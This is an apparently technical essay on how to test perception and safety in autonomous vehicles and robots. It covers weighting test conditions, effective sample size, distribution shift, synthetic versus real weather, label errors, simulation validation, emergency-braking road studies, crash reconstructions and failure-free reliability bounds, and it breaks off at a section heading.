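An operational design domain such as "city streets, day and night, up to moderate rain" describes where and when the car drives. The team has to translate it into conditions that disturb a sensor. Darkness and rain follow directly from the description, but their side effects are easy to forget. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) lists wet roads, reflections in glass, icing, dirty windscreens, moving wipers, shadows and driving towards the sun. The objects the car must detect add more conditions, such as reflective clothing, odd shapes and crowding.

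The team then estimates how often each condition occurs. Suppose 90% of encounters happen in clear weather, 8% in rain and 2% in low sun, and the detector misses 2%, 5% and 20% of objects respectively. Its miss rate in operation is

0.90 × 2% + 0.08 × 5% + 0.02 × 20% = 2.6%

Low sun adds as much to this total as rain does, although it is only a quarter as common. A random sample of 1,000 encounters would include only about 20 in low sun, and four misses among those 20 would give a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 44% for the miss rate. A better approach is to collect several hundred encounters in every condition and weight the results by each condition's share of encounters in operation.

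Without the weights, the same three results average 9%, more than three times the true rate. This mistake is easy to make with public datasets. ACDC, a collection of real street scenes in bad conditions, has 4,006 images spread evenly over night, fog, rain and snow, according to *ICM* (2026). That balance is good for measuring each condition, but an average over all the images counts fog as a quarter of all driving.

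Rare conditions are hard to find in raw recordings. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) uses classifiers to preselect hazardous frames, which saves a lot of searching. The classifiers miss hazards they can't recognise, so a team should also label a random sample of frames.

A weather label can be too coarse to explain a result. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) ran five lidar detectors on winter recordings from Michigan and sorted the frames by the number of snowflakes in each scan. All five did better in heavier snow. Digitally removing the flakes raised average precision by a mean of 6.72%, so falling snow does harm detection, but the frames from heavier snowfall still scored higher. The cars in those frames returned more laser points, probably because settled snow makes a car slightly bigger and less mirror-like. Recordings from Ontario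 showed a similar but less steady trend.

A team that recorded only "light snow" and "heavy snow" could conclude that snow helps its detector. That conclusion would be wrong for pedestrians if snow settles on them differently, which Yang and Bos have not yet tested. Recording the distance and number of laser points for every object makes such explanations possible and also lets the team measure how conditions combine. Cao and colleagues found that long distance and few laser points together hurt detection by more than the sum of their separate effects, so testing each condition separately would underestimate the problem.

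### Deriving conditions with CV-HAZOP

Engineers who brainstorm a list of conditions mostly write down what they have already seen. Chemical engineers have a more systematic technique, hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which dates from the early 1970s. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve, for which analysts combine the parameter "flow" with the guide words "too much" and ask what would happen. The standard guide words do not fit the tasks of an automated vehicle, so the technique must be adapted somewhat.

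In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, to computer vision. They traced how information travels from a light source through the air to an object, into a camera and through the algorithm. They divided this route into seven parts with 52 parameters in total and combined every parameter with each of 17 guide words. The 884 combinations yielded 947 meaningful entries, because some combinations have several meanings. The examples below come from their paper and from the published *CV-HAZOP Checklist*.

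| Part and parameter | Guide word | Deviation | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources, number | More | The scene has too few shadows | Algorithms that use shadows go wrong |
| Object, texture | No | The surface looks uniform | Two cameras cannot match its points |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses one with another |
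| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The algorithm takes the mirrored scene for real |

Six experts then used the list to check datasets for stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing the images of two cameras. They judged 289 hazards relevant and 552 irrelevant, and could not decide on the other 106 from the images alone. KITTI's 194 image pairs contained 76 of the 289 relevant hazards, or 26%. Two indoor datasets contained 34 and 57 of them. All three datasets lacked many effects that involve several light sources, the air or the sensor.

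The hazards make vision harder. Six stereo algorithms made between 1.05 and 2.23 times as many errors in the areas the experts had marked as in the images overall. Zendel (2017) repeated the exercise in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* with nine algorithms and more datasets, and the frames with hazards again tended to be difficult.

The method takes a lot of expert time. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine experts spent a year on the analysis, although later teams can reuse the list. More importantly, the list gives no frequencies, so a team can learn from it that mirrored scenes need testing, but not how many to collect or how much weight to give them. A single image with glare is enough to tick off an entry, even though it provides almost no information about the miss rate in glare. The parameters describe cameras, so a team that relies on radar would have to redo much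 of the analysis.

### Ten thousand frames, 390 observations

Suppose a team does collect each condition and ends up with 10,000 frames. If they come from 200 scenes of 50 frames each, the team has tested far less than the number suggests. Misses cluster, so a second frame of the same dark van adds little information. Statisticians express this with the effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would give an equally precise average:

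effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per scene, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same scene. The effective sample size is n when ρ = 0 and falls to the number of scenes when ρ = 1, because all frames from a scene then give the same result. For ρ = 0.5, the team's test set has an effective sample size of 10,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 390.

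If the detector misses 5% of objects in this test, treating the frames as independent gives a 95% interval of 4.6% to 5.4%. The correct interval is about 2.8% to 7.2%. In the stopped-car calculation, using 7.2% instead of 5.4% would raise the crash estimate more than twentyfold.

The formula also shows how to spend a labelling budget. The table assumes ρ = 0.5 throughout.

| Scenes | Frames per scene | Frames to label | Effective sample size |
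|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 392 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 396 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 400 | 25 | 10,000 | 769 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 3,333 |

Doubling the frames per scene achieves practically nothing. Labelling only five frames in each scene keeps 85% of the information for a tenth of the work, and the team can spend the savings on new scenes. (It still needs some complete scenes to measure how long the gaps in detection last.)

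The value of 0.5 is only an example, and the team has to estimate ρ from its own results. A simple alternative is to draw whole scenes at random from the test set, with replacement, recalculate the miss rate, and repeat this a thousand times. The spread of the results gives the interval without needing ρ.

Scenes can also resemble one another. According to *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), the 7,000 lidar frames in the Ontario recordings that Yang and Bos used come from 75 drives covering just over 20 km on three days. With ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 150. For questions about the weather, it may be closer to three, because all the drives on one day probably had similar snow. The Michigan set has 4,100 frames, but Yang and Bos made them by rotating 2,050 full-circle scans, so each moment appears twice.

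The same problem affects machines that never use a road. *Zephyron* (2026) describes a solar-assisted mobile robot with an arm, intended for environmental surveys, and includes a test plan. Under the plan, developers count runs instead of frames and test the robot's vision on sites or runs kept out of training. If a robot records 30,000 frames at only three sites, the team can hardly estimate from them how it will do at a fourth.

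### What happens when conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training or test data and those in operation. It can cause very large drops in performance. *WILD SAM* (Khatounabadi, Lu and Radha, 2026) trained two lidar detectors on summer recordings and tested them on separate recordings from summer, snow and rain, with about 2,000 frames per condition. The table gives average precision for one of the detectors, Voxel-RCNN.

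| Test weather | Cars | Pedestrians | Bikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 69.0% | 58.9% | 43.7% |
| Snow | 21.0% | 29.5% | 22.5% |
| Rain | 16.5% | 33.5% | 2.7% |

The other detector, PV-RCNN++, fell from 65.3% to 23.5% for cars in snow and to 20.9% in rain. These results do not contradict those of Yang and Bos, who compared light snow with heavy snow, not with summer. Some of the drop may come from differences in traffic or streets, since the recordings come from different drives.

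Retraining helped some classes more than others. Khatounabadi and colleagues retrained Voxel-RCNN with simulated snow and with real snow recordings that the summer detector had labelled. Average precision in snow rose by 13.5 points for pedestrians, almost half of what the detector had lost, but by only 4.2 of the 48 points lost for cars. A team shouldn't assume that a fix for one class will work for the others.

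The effect of a new city is harder to isolate. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a camera detector in Singapore and tested it in Boston, where it reached an mAP of 10.2%. The same detector reached 16.5% after training on both cities, but with 28,130 training samples instead of 12,435. The amount of data probably explains only a small part of the gap. When they halved the real training data in a version that also used synthetic images, mAP fell by 0.6 points.

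However, both scores are oddly low. Cao and colleagues measured 55.0% for the released version of the same detector, StreamPETR, on the usual nuScenes validation set. The experiment is decent evidence that an unfamiliar city lowers a detector's score, but the drop may be a different size for a well-trained detector. A cleaner test would train one detector on 12,000 samples from Singapore and another on 12,000 from Boston, then compare them on Boston scenes left out of both training sets.

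Recordings from different datasets often differ in several ways at once. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) compares lidar detectors in snow after training on different mixtures of recordings. Adding some of the Ontario snow recordings to clear-weather KITTI training data improved the results by a large margin for every class. But the Ontario recordings came from a different country, in different weather, and were made with a 32-channel lidar instead of KITTI's 64-channel one, so the improvement does not show which of these differences mattered most.

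Differences in car size between countries can also lower a detector's score. *CornerPoint3D* (2025) points out that detectors estimate the full extent of a partly visible object from the sizes they learned in training, which easily goes wrong when average sizes differ. If the detector draws a perfectly centred box that is 12% too small in length, width and height, the overlap with the true box is 0.88³, or 68%. KITTI requires 70% overlap, so the car counts as missed, although a planner would probably brake for it. Part of a measured drop between countries may therefore be harmless, and the team should check how much of the drop remains under a more lenient matching rule.

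A camera's mounting and lens can affect detection even within a single car. Cao and colleagues found that the camera detector found a smaller share of objects than the lidar detector, by an average of 7 percentage points ahead of the vehicle and 20 points behind it. They suspect that the rear camera's wider lens caused the larger gap. A drone changes the viewpoint much more, because its camera points down at roofs that a car's camera rarely captures. *MonoCT* (2025) reports that its method for adapting a camera detector to new data improves accuracy on drone and roadside images, but a team that moves a detector from a car to a drone should still plan for a completely new test set.

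### Synthetic weather and real weather

Data from real bad weather is slow to collect, so many robustness benchmarks alter clear images or scans by computer instead. The original labels remain valid, so the altered data doesn't need to be labeled again. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes one such benchmark, KITTI-C, which applies 27 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

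In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested how well results on altered images predict results in real weather. They used models that assign every pixel to a class such as "road" or "person", all trained on clear city images. They scored each model on 15 synthetic corruptions at medium severity and on the real images in ACDC, then calculated how the synthetic and real scores correlated across models.

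| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that researchers do not need to photograph bad conditions, which goes too far even for choosing between models. A correlation of 0.270 means that the brightness test accounts for about 7% of the variation in night performance. Artificial frost also predicts performance in real fog better than artificial fog does, which is suspicious. The likeliest explanation is that good models do well on most things, so the correlations partly reflect the models' general quality rather than how realistic the artificial weather is.

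For a safety case, these correlations have the same limit as those between benchmark scores and collisions, because they could hold even if every model lost five points in synthetic snow and 30 in real snow. The severity settings do not solve this, because they do not correspond to a measured amount of rain or fog. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics match those of real photographs, but it states that this does not check whether the models would rank the same way in natural weather.

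The evidence for lidar is mixed. Khatounabadi and colleagues also trained with simulated weather alone, which raised Voxel-RCNN's mAP in real snow from 24.3% to 32.0% but lowered PV-RCNN++'s in real rain from 21.4% to 20.2%. Simulated snow can mislead, according to Yang and Bos, because the usual simulators add flakes to the air but leave the cars clean, omitting the effect that dominated in the Michigan recordings.

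Synthetic corruption is good for finding weaknesses early and for checking that a new version of the network has not become more fragile. The miss rates in the safety case should come from real data, at least until the team has shown that synthetic and real miss rates agree for its own sensor in each condition.

### Wrong labels and leaked scenes

A test can't measure a miss rate much lower than the error rate of its labels. If 1% of the "pedestrians" in the test set are really statues or bushes, a perfect detector appears to miss 1% of pedestrians.

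Overlooking people is a more dangerous labelling error, because the people labellers overlook are often hard for the detector too. Suppose 10,000 pedestrians appear in the images and the labellers overlook 200 of them. The detector misses 300 pedestrians, including 150 of those 200. The measured miss rate is then 150 out of 9,800 labelled pedestrians, or about 1.5%, when the true rate is 3%. The test also counts the detector's correct detections of the other 50 overlooked pedestrians as false alarms.

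Teams often recheck the frames in which the detector and the labels disagree. That would recover the 50 but none of the 150, so someone also has to relabel a random sample of frames without seeing the existing labels or the detector's output. A second sensor can also help if it does not fail in the same places. KITTI uses a laser scanner to establish the true distances for its stereo images. Zendel and colleagues found that the scanner supplied a distance for 45.7% of all pixels but only 37.4% of those in hazardous areas, because reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials also disturb the laser.

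Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the training process. If a team shuffles all its frames and sets aside a fifth for testing, nearly every test frame has a neighbour from the same scene in the training set, and the network can do well by memorizing objects from that scene. Cao and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by putting all objects from a scene in the same split. For a car that will drive in new places, the team should assign each street or city entirely to training or to testing, since a second drive down the same street shows the same parked cars and buildings.

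Unlabelled data can leak as well. Qian and colleagues used unlabelled videos of Boston to make synthetic images that imitate the city's look, and with these they raised the Singapore detector's mAP there from 10.2% to 13.1%. This is a legitimate way to prepare for a known city, but it does not show how well the detector would work in a city that nobody had filmed. *MonoCT* also learns from unlabelled images, but it removes the validation images from them first.

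Developers can even leak information by looking at the score. Suppose they try 20 versions of a network, each with a true miss rate of 5%, on the test set with an effective size of 390. If the versions make unrelated errors, the luckiest one will show a miss rate of around 3%. Similar versions make similar errors, so the real effect is usually smaller. This is why the *Zephyron* plan fixes the acceptance thresholds before anyone evaluates the held-out data, and why a team needs a final test set that it uses only once.

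### Conditions nobody listed

A test set could cover every entry on a checklist and still lack a condition that causes a crash. CV-HAZOP is among the most systematic of these checklists, but Zendel and colleagues do not consider it final and expect to add lessons from systems in operation. It had grown from 947 entries to more than 1,000 by the time *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* was published. Coverage percentages are also misleading because they count every entry equally. A test set that covers 99% of the list may lack low sun, which some cars encounter on every commute.

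Nobody can list the unknown conditions, but a team can estimate how often they will turn up. During test drives, it logs every surprise, meaning a condition that disturbs perception and is not on the list, and sorts the surprises into kinds. Suppose kind i occurs at random, λᵢ times per kilometre on average. After T kilometres, the expected number of kinds that have occurred exactly once is

Σ λᵢT × e^(−λᵢT)

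A kind has not occurred at all with probability e^(−λᵢT), so the expected rate at which new kinds will appear from then on is

Σ λᵢ × e^(−λᵢT)

The sums differ only by the factor T, so dividing the number of kinds that occurred exactly once by the distance driven estimates the rate of new kinds of surprise. This is a version of the Good–Turing estimate. If a team has driven 100,000 km and 12 kinds of surprise have occurred exactly once, it should expect a new kind about every 8,300 km. With a count of only 12, the estimate could easily be wrong by half.

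The estimate is useful because a team that counts the problems it has fixed can overestimate its progress. If 1,000 kinds of surprise each occur once in a million kilometres, the team will meet a surprise about every 1,000 km. After 100,000 km, it will have met about 95 of the kinds. Fixing all 95 would reduce the rate by only about a tenth, to one surprise every 1,100 km. The team could see this in its log, because about 90 of the 95 kinds would have occurred only once. If most kinds had occurred many times, the team could be more confident that few common ones remained.

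Not every surprise is dangerous, so the team also has to estimate what share would lead to hazardous behaviour. It must define the kinds of surprise before counting them, because finer categories raise the estimate. "Animal on the road" may have occurred 30 times, for example, while "escaped ostrich" occurred once. Someone also has to notice each surprise. If the detector misses a grey trailer in fog and the safety driver happens to brake anyway, the trailer may never enter the log. The estimate applies only to the routes, seasons and sensors of the test drives, so the team cannot use a summer log from Singapore to predict how many new surprises the same car would meet in a Boston winter.

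## What simulation, test tracks and laboratory trials add

A team that has no recordings of winter driving can create those conditions in a simulator, on a test track or in a laboratory instead of waiting for snow. There it can repeat a dangerous situation as often as it likes and see how the machine's own actions change the outcome. But because the team chooses the situations, a good result applies to the road only if those situations resemble real ones and the team knows how often they occur.

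| Setting | What the team controls | What is real | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Weather, streets, other road users | The driving software | Real light, sensors and people |
| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | Simulated sensor inputs, timing, faults | The onboard computer and its software | Real surroundings |
| Test track | Speeds, paths, lighting, dummies | The whole vehicle | Ordinary traffic |
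| Robot laboratory | Objects, their positions, lighting | The robot and its contact with objects | The variety of homes and factories |

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose in *AI Sandboxes* that a claim about deployment should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. They imagine a robot arm that passes a large suite of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact with a real object, because the simulation idealised the gripper and left out clock jitter. More runs of the same simulation would not have exposed either problem. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a milder real case, a robot arm for catching space debris. Its requirements looked satisfactory in simulation, but tests on a physical rig showed that they did not fully account for the hardware's limits.

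### Where a driving simulator can go wrong

Simulated camera images can look convincing and still cause different perception errors from real ones. For example, a detector might miss 5% of pedestrians in both, but miss people in dark coats on real streets and people against brick walls in the simulator. The matching rates would then be a coincidence, and the team would spend its time fixing the wrong errors. Many simulators avoid this problem by giving the planner a list of objects instead of images, sometimes with artificial errors added, as Piazzoni and colleagues did. This is a reasonable way to test a planner, but the error rates have to come from real recordings.

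Simulated road users also have to react like people. Suppose two cars drive 15 m apart at 54 km/h, and the one in front brakes to a stop for an object that isn't there. If both brake equally hard, the second car needs a gap of 15 m for every second its driver takes to react. A simulated driver who reacts in 0.5 s stops with 7.5 m to spare, but a real driver who takes 1.5 s hits the car in front. If all the simulated drivers reacted that quickly, this kind of phantom braking would look harmless.

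Even a simulator that gets both of these right gives no crash rate until the team knows how often each situation occurs. This matters most in accelerated testing, where developers deliberately simulate rare, dangerous situations far more often than they would occur on the road. They correct for this by weighting each result:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, and cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The situation xᵢ has probability p on the road and q in the test. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes very hard in one encounter out of 10,000, and the car being tested crashes in a tenth of those encounters and in no others. The true rate is one crash per 100,000 encounters, so 10,000 ordinary runs would probably contain none. If the team makes half of the 10,000 runs hard-braking ones, about 500 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight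 of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in 100,000. The team would need about 56 million ordinary runs to get an equally precise estimate.

The method does reduce the number of simulation runs needed, but its result is only as accurate as p. If hard braking is actually five times as common as the team assumed, the true crash rate is five times as high as the estimate, and the simulation would not reveal the error. The simulation also leaves out any situation that nobody modelled.

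### Comparing simulated and physical runs

To check a simulator, a team runs a sample of scenarios physically, recreates each one in the simulator with the same software, and compares each pair of results. The team should choose the scenarios at random from those it wants to make claims about, decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, and withhold some pairs from the engineers who tune the simulator. It should also repeat the physical runs, because the same set-up can give different outcomes.

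Comparing only the outcomes of simulated and real tests is risky, because errors in the simulation can cancel out. Suppose a simulated car detects an obstacle 0.1 s later than the real car but brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 7. At 40 km/h, the late detection adds 1.1 m to the stopping distance and the stronger braking removes 1.1 m, so both cars stop in the same place. At 80 km/h, the delay adds 2.2 m but the braking removes 4.4 m, so the simulated car stops more than 2 m short of where the real one does. Comparing the time of first detection and the deceleration as well would have revealed both errors at 40 km/h.

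Under the European type-approval rules of 2022, manufacturers can use simulation as evidence if they show that the simulator is credible for its intended use. They must describe the simulator's scope, assumptions and limits, check the code and numerical calculations, and identify which inputs most affect the results. They must also compare the results with physical tests and characterise the remaining uncertainty. Manufacturers largely choose their own accuracy measures and thresholds, but must justify them. Approval of a simulator therefore does not guarantee a particular level of accuracy, and a reviewer should still ask for the paired simulation and physical test results.

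### Many simulated robot trials and a few real ones

Robot researchers use this comparison to estimate the success rate of a policy, a trained program that turns camera images into arm movements. After each physical trial, someone has to record the result and put the objects back, so most studies report a success rate from only 20 to 40 trials. Simulated trials take little work, but the simulator may be biased.

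Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine the two with a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average score in the additional simulations + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose a robot scores 0.70 on average in 60 physical trials and 0.80 in simulated copies of the same trials. The simulator overestimates the score by 0.10. If the robot then averages 0.78 in 2,000 additional simulations, the corrected estimate is 0.68. The confidence interval accounts for how much the difference varies from pair to pair, so a poor simulator makes the interval wider but still valid.

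Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a digital model of each from a single photograph. Each attempt scored 1 if the arm moved the object to its destination, or a fraction of a point for partial progress. They evaluated two policies. One was trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and the other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further on seven objects.

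| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three of those positions | −0.05 | None |

Adding 700 simulated objects to the 60 tested physically reduced the width of the 90% interval for the tomato policy's average score from 0.187 to 0.160. The gain is modest, partly because each of the 60 physical results was already an average over five attempts.

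The last row of the table shows that leaving out one starting position removed the correlation entirely. That position was harder than the others both in reality and in simulation, so the simulator could predict that the robot would do worse there, but not which objects would cause trouble in the three easy positions, where the robot usually succeeded. A high correlation across easy and hard conditions may therefore disappear within the narrower range of conditions in which a company plans to operate.

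Badithela and colleagues tested up to 50,000 simulated trials and found that the interval stopped shrinking noticeably after about 5,000, because the variation in the 60 pairs set a lower limit on its width. If real and simulated scores vary equally, the method helps only when their correlation is above 0.5. Other methods weight the simulations by how informative they are, but even with ideal weights and unlimited simulations, the share of physical trials saved is at most the square of the correlation, so saving 90% would require a correlation of at least about 0.95.

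The guarantee also requires the physical and simulated objects to come from the same population. Here the additional objects came from a separate digital library, which the researchers filtered for similar categories and shapes. If those objects were easier to grasp than the real ones, the estimate would be too high, and the pairs could not correct it because they contain none of the library's objects. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same statistical method for fine manipulation and builds its simulated scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs them from photographs. This may make the images more realistic, but the physical and simulated objects must still come from the same population.

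These methods are much better suited to measuring a 70% success rate than an injury rate of one in 100,000 attempts. Sixty pairs will almost certainly contain no injury, so they cannot show whether the simulator produces injuries at the right rate.

### Emergency braking on the track and on the road

Automatic emergency braking is one of the few systems whose test results can be compared with its later performance on the road, because millions of cars have it and police reports record their crashes. The comparison suggests that track tests reveal a system's weaknesses but don't reliably predict how many crashes it will prevent.

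The main American road study, by PARTS (2025), a partnership between carmakers and the US government, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. The researchers did not know how far each car had driven, so they measured exposure by how often cars were hit from behind, which a car's own emergency braking should not affect much. Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 115,248 times and were hit from behind 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without it, the ratio was 467,649 to 618,350, or 0.76. The ratio was therefore 58% lower for cars with the system, or 49% lower (95% interval 48% to 50%) after adjustment for the driver, the conditions and the age of the model.

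The estimate has been stable. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) put the reduction at 50% after an update with more data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found that it rose from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023. Across all model years, the reduction in crashes with a fatal or serious injury was only 41.8%, so the 50% figure does not imply that deaths fell by half.

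No one would have predicted these figures from track ratings. The original IIHS test sent cars towards a stationary dummy car at 20 and 40 km/h. According to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention*, the institute dropped it at the end of 2022 because every car was earning the top rating. Yet about half of the relevant crashes were still happening. The test also covered only a small fraction of rear-end crashes, and IIHS found that the systems were preventing crashes at higher speeds too. PARTS even found them less effective on roads with lower speed limits.

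A government test gives more direct evidence, because PARTS could match its results to individual models. In one version, a car travelling at 72 km/h approaches another moving at 32 km/h and has to brake by itself. Models that failed prevented fewer crashes on the road than average, so the test is somewhat informative. But models with no results on file did better than average, a finding PARTS advises readers to interpret with caution. A pass or fail also cannot predict the size of the benefit.

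The road data also revealed weaknesses that the old IIHS test could not. PARTS found the systems less effective in the dark, on wet roads and on curves, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck. The current IIHS test, run at 50 to 70 km/h, includes a motorcycle and a semitrailer. IIHS reports that more than 77% of the 2026 models tested so far have earned one of the two best ratings, so this test may also soon stop distinguishing between cars.

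Poor performance in the dark, the main weakness of pedestrian crash avoidance systems in track tests, also appeared on the road. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports both road results and track tests of eight small SUVs in darkness. On the track, ratings generally dropped one level from daylight with high beams and two with low beams. The exception was a radar-only car, which did about as well in the dark as in daylight but had the worst daylight result. Later that year the institute introduced official night ratings, and more than half of the first 23 vehicles received the lowest score or no credit, according to FenderBender's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022).

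| Condition | Reduction in pedestrian crashes (IIHS) |
|---|---|
| All | 27% |
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with street lighting | 33% |
| Night, without street lighting | None found |
| Speed limit of 40 km/h or less | 32% |
| Speed limit of 80 km/h or more | None found |
| Car turning | None found |

Three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, so a team that knew only the good daylight ratings would have missed much of the problem. However, the detailed results come from fewer than 650 crashes, so finding no benefit does not rule out a small one.

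The overall size of the benefit is much less certain than for rear-end crashes. IIHS based its 27% estimate on nearly 1,500 crashes. PARTS analyzed about 17,000 crashes and found a reduction of only 9%, with an interval of 3% to 14%. IIHS compared cars of the same model with and without the system. PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters, whom some systems may not detect. PARTS found no difference between light and dark, but it may have had too few crashes to detect one.

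The 9% also depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. The unadjusted PARTS counts give a reduction of about 26%, so the adjustments remove almost two-thirds of it. If cars with pedestrian braking are hit from behind 10% more often because they brake more abruptly, PARTS overstates their exposure and the true reduction is close to zero. The same error would lower the rear-end result only from 49% to 44%. PARTS cites comparisons based on distance driven to support its exposure measure, but the pedestrian figure should still carry much less weight than the rear-end one.

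Track scores exceed crash reductions on the road partly because nobody brakes in a track test. On the road most drivers do, and the crashes that remain tend to happen in conditions that are also hard for a camera. Suppose a system avoids 90% of collisions in daylight and 30% in the dark. It would avoid 78% of collisions in a track test with four-fifths of its runs in daylight, but only 45% on the road if three-quarters of the crashes that drivers fail to avoid on their own happen in the dark.

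Test speeds also matter. Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybertruck, Volkswagen ID Buzz, Ford F-150 Lightning, And More New EVs* describes the current IIHS pedestrian test, which has ten parts, eight of them at night. In the parts where the dummy crosses the road, the car travels at no more than 40 km/h. Streetsblog USA (2025) reports that more than 80% of American pedestrian deaths between 2018 and 2022 occurred on roads with limits of about 56 km/h or more. It also reports that the AAA tests that put night-time avoidance at 60% were run at only 40 km/h and in ideal conditions.

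Small departures from a standard test can also change the result. Automotive Fleet reports that automatic braking in four 2026 models prevented collisions in AAA's standardised intersection scenarios, but three of the cars crashed when the other vehicle turned. Developers can tune a system to a published test, so a safety team should vary the angles, speeds and timing, and keep some variations secret from the developers.

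### Replaying the crashes that people had

Simulated scenarios are more convincing when the developer did not invent them. One option is to reconstruct real crashes from police records and simulate the automated car in place of one of the people involved.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, published the best-known study of this kind in 2021. It reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. In 52 simulations, Waymo's software replaced the road user who had started the conflict, and it avoided every crash. In another 39, the software replaced the road user who had to respond. It avoided 82% of those crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the rest, another vehicle hit the car it was driving from behind.

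The strongest argument for such a study is that it covers the most important events, which a test fleet would almost never encounter. At average American rates, people drive about 10 billion km for every 72 fatal crashes. If the selection rule is fixed in advance, the developer also can't leave out difficult crashes. The whole set can be repeated with each new version of the software.

The perfect score in the first group is less impressive than it looks, because many fatal crashes start with someone speeding, running a red light or driving drunk, and a machine that obeys traffic law avoids these without facing an emergency. The responding role is a harder test, especially when the software is compared with a good driver. In a 2022 follow-up, Waymo simulated a model of a human who is sober and always watching the road. That model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and the software avoided 75%,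 a difference of only a few crashes.

Reconstructions are also uncertain, because investigators often estimate speeds from damage and skid marks. If the true speed was 10% higher than the estimate, the braking distance was 21% longer. The team should therefore simulate each crash over a range of plausible speeds and timings. It should also state whether the software had to detect the other road user from realistic sensor data, since a simulation that gives the software the true positions tests only its planning.

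The main weakness would remain even if every reconstruction were perfect. The set contains crashes that humans had, and none that only a machine would cause. If h is the human crash rate, a is the share of those crashes that the machine avoids, and n is the rate of new crashes, the machine's crash rate is

(1 − a) × h + n

Suppose human drivers have ten serious crashes per 100 million km and the machine avoids nine of them. The reconstruction study would report that 90% were avoided, regardless of how many new crashes the machine causes. If it causes two, the total is three and it is much safer than human drivers, but if it causes 12, the total is 13 and it is less safe.

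New crashes could come from braking for objects that aren't there, from stopping in a fast lane after a sensor fault, or from failing at something that people do without thinking. Drivers routinely deal with cyclists, roadworks and hand signals without crashing, so these encounters never enter the police records from which the set comes. Adding near misses to the simulations helps a little, but most of those are also situations that people find difficult. To estimate n, a team has to observe the machine in a large amount of ordinary traffic that wasn't selected for being dangerous.

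## How much failure-free operation a reliability claim needs

How much ordinary traffic is enough depends on the failure rate that the team wants to claim. Suppose a machine fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. It then completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

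(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If a robot arm picks up an object in 50 attempts out of 50, its failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%. At that rate, an arm that attempts 1,000 picks a day would fail about 58 times.

The 95% confidence means that a machine worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It does not mean that this particular arm has a 95% probability of being better than the bound.

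The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that someone notices every failure. Fifty attempts with the same mug provide little evidence about other objects. The team must also set the number of trials in advance. If it restarts the count after every failure, even an arm with a 5.8% failure rate will reach 50 successes in a row after about 330 attempts on average.

A failure during the test raises the bound, but the data are still useful. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to deaths on American roads.

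| Failures seen | Approximate bound | Robot arm, 50 attempts | Miles needed to match the US death rate of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 5.8% | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 9.1% | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 12.1% | 578 million |

### 275 million miles

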